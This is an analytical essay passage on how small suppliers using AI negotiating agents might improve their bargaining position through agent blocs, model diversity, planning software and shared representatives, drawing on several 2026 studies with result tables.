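Sharp and colleagues argue that quantity can compensate for quality. In the August 2026 revision of their paper, they explain that someone with several agents can try many approaches to a task at once, and they cite research in which adding agents helped more on harder tasks. The benefit can fall sharply when the agents are very similar.

Suppose three agents each judge whether an offer is worth accepting, each is right 60 percent of the time, and the bloc follows the majority. If their errors are independent, all three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432, so the majority is right 64.8 percent of the time. If the three always make the same errors, the majority is right only 60 percent of the time, the same as one agent.

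Even when agents are independent, adding more of them improves their majority vote slowly. It would take 17 of them to match a single agent that is right 80 percent of the time. The idea goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who showed in 1785 that a majority of independent jurors converges on the right answer as their number grows, provided each is right more than half the time. *When Agents Disagree* (2026) notes that Ladha (1992) found the effect weaker when jurors' votes are correlated.

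Language models' errors are often highly correlated. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) puts the correlation between copies of the same model at about 0.70, and between small models from four different developers at 0.40. With a correlation of $\rho$, $N$ agents provide as much information as

$$\frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. However many agents there are, this never exceeds $1/\rho$, which is about 1.4 for copies and 2.5 for the different models. In the experiment, accuracy stayed between 66 and 70 percent as the number of copies rose from 5 to 40.

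Voting can also amplify a shared weakness, such as a tendency to concede too easily. If each of three agents would accept a poor opening offer 60 percent of the time, and they decide independently, a majority accepts it 64.8 percent of the time.

A bloc of two has no majority when its agents disagree, but it can require both to approve a deal. If each wrongly accepts 40 percent of bad offers and their errors are independent, both accept a bad offer 16 percent of the time. But if each also wrongly rejects 40 percent of good offers, at least one blocks a good offer 64 percent of the time. The rule makes the bloc reject more offers without making it better at telling good ones from bad, though it may still help agents whose main fault is conceding too easily.

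### Identical and mixed blocs

*Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (Yang, Qu and colleagues, 2026), which Sharp and colleagues cite, directly compares groups of identical agents with mixed groups. Groups of 2 to 16 agents answered questions from seven benchmarks on subjects such as arithmetic, logic and medicine. The agents ran on three small open models from different developers. They either answered separately and then voted, or debated for four rounds. Agents in the mixed groups had different models, different personas (such as a mathematician or a careful logician), or both. The table gives the results for voting.

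| Group | Agents needed to match 16 identical ones | Accuracy at that size | Best accuracy at any size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 16 | 65.3% | 65.5% |
| Different personas | 8 | 65.4% | 66.0% |
| Different models | 4 | 67.3% | 71.5% |
| Different models and personas | 2 | 67.7% | 76.9% |

Two fully mixed agents did slightly better than 16 identical ones, and the results for debate were similar. Groups of identical agents stopped improving at about four agents, and mixed groups at about eight. Personas added little when the agents ran on the same model, so two suppliers that use the same cheap agent probably can't make up for the lack of variety by giving each copy a different role.

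The comparison is less favourable to mixed groups than it looks. The figures for identical groups are averages over the three models, including the weakest, so a mixed group might beat that average partly because it contains a better model. The comparison doesn't show whether adding a partner's agent improves on the better of the two alone, which is what a supplier wants to know.

Using models from different developers does not guarantee different errors either. *The Interaction Tax* (2026) compares scores from Claude, GPT and Gemini models on several tasks. The correlations between models were negative on a molecule-design task (−0.20 to −0.45), so one model tended to do well where another did badly. They were positive on a route-planning task (0.38 to 0.50). The comparison did not include bargaining, so it is unclear how much the models' negotiating errors overlap.

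These studies measure task performance, not bargaining. Their questions have correct answers, and no opponent is trying to exploit mistakes. *When Agents Disagree* points out that there is no obvious thing to vote on when the output is open-ended text. A bloc's agents can vote on whether to accept an offer of 4, but they can't easily vote on how to word a counteroffer or which fact to reveal first.

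Diversity could also help a bloc in a simpler way, by giving it a choice of speaker. Liang and Xu found that flagship models from different developers differed greatly in how firmly they bargained as sellers. If A's agent gives in easily and B's doesn't, B's agent should negotiate for both. The bloc then has the bargaining weight of B's agent, and it only needs to know which agent is firmer.

### Dividing the work

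In a negotiation, one agent could calculate what each offer is worth, another could track what the buyer wants, and a third could write the messages. The best evidence that such a team can match a larger model comes from *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (Żywot, Chen and colleagues, 2026), although its tasks didn't involve bargaining.

Żywot and colleagues tested teams in which a planner breaks a problem into parts and sends each part to a specialist. One specialist searches the web, one runs code and one reads files. The specialists report to the planner and can't talk to one another. The researchers compared a team built on an 8-billion-parameter model with a single 32-billion-parameter model from the same family that had direct access to tools. They also tested the smaller model alone with the same access. The table shows the percentage of correct answers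 on three benchmarks when the planner or single model reasoned before acting.

| System | GAIA (tool use) | AIME (mathematics) | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 21.8 | 40.0 | 45.5 |
| Team with a small planner | 23.0 | 55.0 | 58.6 |
| Large model alone | 23.0 | 45.0 | 60.1 |

The team matched the large model on GAIA, beat it on AIME and came close on GPQA. The large model led by 1 and 2.5 points on two other benchmarks. The AIME scores are consistent with a set of 60 problems, so the team's ten-point lead may amount to only six problems.

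The planner affected the team's score far more than the specialists did. On GAIA, the team with the small planner scored 23.0 with specialists of 1.7 billion parameters, 23.0 with 8 billion and 23.6 with 32 billion. When the planner didn't reason first, the score with 8-billion-parameter specialists fell to 12.7. If bargaining works the same way, a coalition gains little by adding specialists to a planner that chooses the wrong concessions.

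A supplier may not need a partner to divide the work. Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow*, found that one agent playing every role in turn could match a team of agents running on the same model, on benchmarks that included coding, mathematics and travel planning. This is because a model given the same instructions and history produces the same distribution of answers, whether it is labelled as one agent or several.

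If two suppliers use the same cheap model, dividing the work between them therefore gains them nothing that either could not get alone. A partner can still contribute a different model, or information such as the prices S offered it last year. How the partners share that information also matters. *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the most efficient group size was one agent when communication was by free-text debate, while structured communication could support larger groups. A shared table of offers and limits may therefore help a bloc more than a long discussion between its agents.

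### Planning software in real negotiations

Zhu and colleagues tested a division of work in negotiations. Before each message, their software has a model do two jobs privately. The model first updates a record of the offers so far and the other side's apparent priorities and limits. It then plans the round, including what to ask for and which concessions to trade. The same model does all the jobs, so any single supplier could use the software.

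When each model negotiated a job offer with a copy of itself, the software helped the weaker performers most. The table shows the average total value of the models' agreements as a percentage of the maximum. For comparison, 23 pairs of business-school students averaged 87.4 percent.

| Model | Without the software | With the software |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95.3% | 94.8% |
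| Grok-3 | 85.4% | 96.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.0% | 90.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.4% | 86.0% |

Six of the 13 models improved by a statistically significant margin. In a separate test of 12 models, three improved with record-keeping alone and six with record-keeping and planning. This fits the finding in the first section that agents often understand the other side's preferences but fail to act on them. If so, a bloc should put more effort into planning concessions than into modelling the buyer.

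However, the averages cover only negotiations that ended in a verified agreement. Gemini 2.5 Flash reached one in all 20 attempts without the software but in only 12 with it, and Grok-3's count fell from 19 to 15. If the other negotiations count as zero, both models did worse with the software. The extra notes may also overload some models. In negotiations over several issues, Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy in calculating its payoffs fell from 80 to 57 percent.

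A larger total between two copies of a model doesn't mean that a weak agent will do better against a strong one. Zhu and colleagues also had different models negotiate with each other, and estimated each model's skill in games with and without the software. Their formula converts a gap in skill into an expected share. The table applies the formula to three models facing GPT-5. It leaves out any advantage from role or speaking order.

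| Model facing GPT-5 | Several issues, without | Several issues, with | Price only, without | Price only, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-4.5 | 45% | 43% | 27% | 26% |
| Grok-3 Mini | 46% | 43% | 34% | 40% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 41% | 39% | 44% |

These estimates are uncertain by roughly three percentage points either way. In negotiations over several issues, ERNIE-4.5 rose in the rankings with the software but did not get closer to GPT-5. GPT-5 gained on all 12 other models and rose from fourth place to second, even though its total against its own copy barely changed. In price-only negotiations, GPT-5 ranked first with and without the software, but its lead over most of the other models was smaller with it.

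Results differed in other pairings. In negotiations over several issues, ERNIE-4.5's expected share against Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 41 to 47 percent. So the software can narrow a particular gap, but it doesn't reliably bring weak agents closer to strong ones when everyone uses it. The results don't show what happens if only the weaker side has it. Any advantage from that would probably be temporary, since S's owner could install the same software. S's owner could also copy better instructions, such as the prompts that raised win rates in O'Neill and colleagues' territory game.

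### Paying for a stronger representative

The most direct remedy is to hire a better negotiator and share the cost. Suppose a representative as skilled as S charges 0.3 per negotiation. If A and B bargain separately at fixed prices, hiring one raises each agent's income from 0.8 to 1.0, which doesn't cover the fee, so neither does. If they bargain as a bloc, hiring one raises their joint income from 4 to 5 for a single fee, leaving them 0.7 better off. Forming a bloc can therefore make a skilled negotiator worth hiring, as well as improving the members' position.

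The lock and key makers should hire separately. A better agent would raise each one's income from 3.2 to 4, a gain of 0.5 after the fee. If they shared a representative who bargained for them as a bloc, their joint income before the fee would be 5, less than the 6.4 they already get by bargaining separately.

Suppliers gain less from sharing an agent when the stronger agent is simply a more expensive model. Sharp and colleagues observe that more capable models usually cost more for the same amount of text, but a single supply negotiation may need so little text, relative to the contract's value, that each supplier could afford its own. Sharing helps more when an agent's skill has a high fixed cost. The trained seller in Liu and colleagues' experiment outperformed much larger models, but someone had to pay for its training. Two suppliers could split that expense and pool their records of past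 negotiations. A large manufacturer already has many such records.

Governments could also provide agents for people and firms that can't afford good ones. Sharp and colleagues ask whether a public agent would work better than subsidies for private services, and warn that relying on one provider could lock users in and weaken competition. They also suggest that a good-enough agent may serve for most basic tasks. In bargaining, however, an agent's share depends on how its skill compares with its opponent's, so a public agent that fills in forms well could still lose negotiations if it falls behind the best private ones.

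### Whose interests the representative serves

The members of a bloc rarely want exactly the same contract. Suppose their representative can obtain either a contract worth 3 to A and 2 to B, or one worth 1 to A and 5 to B. The second is worth more in total (6 instead of 5), but A loses 2 by accepting it. Both members gain from the second contract if B pays A between 2 and 3 in compensation. Without that payment, a representative told to maximise the total would still choose the second contract, leaving A worse off.

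The members can agree on a rule for dividing the gains before the talks begin, but the rule may give them a reason to mislead their shared agent. If two members each receive their fallback plus half of what remains, a member that overstates its fallback by 1 takes 0.5 from the other. When both exaggerate, the agent may reject offers that would have benefited everyone. Competing suppliers may also not want to reveal their costs to a shared agent, even though it needs accurate figures to negotiate well.

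The representative could also neglect a member by mistake. In Ali's experiments, agents often proposed plans that left one group worse off even when a plan that benefited everyone was available. A bloc could require its agent to calculate each member's gain before every offer, and have separate software confirm that no member would do worse than its fallback. A provider that earns a fixed amount for every signed contract also has a reason to favour easy agreement, whereas a fee set as a percentage of the members' gains over their fallbacks rewards it for holding out when that would increase those gains.

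### When both sides hire the same model

If A and B hire the model that S uses, they remove the gap in model quality but may not get an even split. In Liang and Xu's games, Qwen3-Max gave up most of the surplus when it sold to a copy of itself, so a sellers' bloc that hired it to face the same model could do very badly. Zhu and colleagues' estimates also show that one role can have an advantage when both sides are equally skilled. Without the planning software, one side could expect about 62 percent of the surplus in the price negotiation, and one side about 56 percent in the licensing scenario. A bloc should therefore test a model in the role it will play.

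Hiring the same model doesn't make the bloc unnecessary either, because S could still play two equally skilled suppliers off against each other.

Another risk of using the same model is that each side can rehearse against a copy of its opponent. S's owner could run thousands of simulated negotiations to learn which opening offers make the model concede. The bloc could do the same, but a large manufacturer probably has more computing power and better market information. Private instructions would make the bloc's agent harder to predict, especially if they set limits that the agent can't override.

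Both sides would also depend on the same provider. Sharp and colleagues note that users who reach a model through its provider's servers may have little control over updates, so an update could change the bloc's bargaining style during a negotiation. The provider might also hold both sides' confidential limits. Before sharing its lowest acceptable price, a bloc would want enforceable assurances that the provider keeps the two accounts separate and doesn't use one customer's data to help the other.
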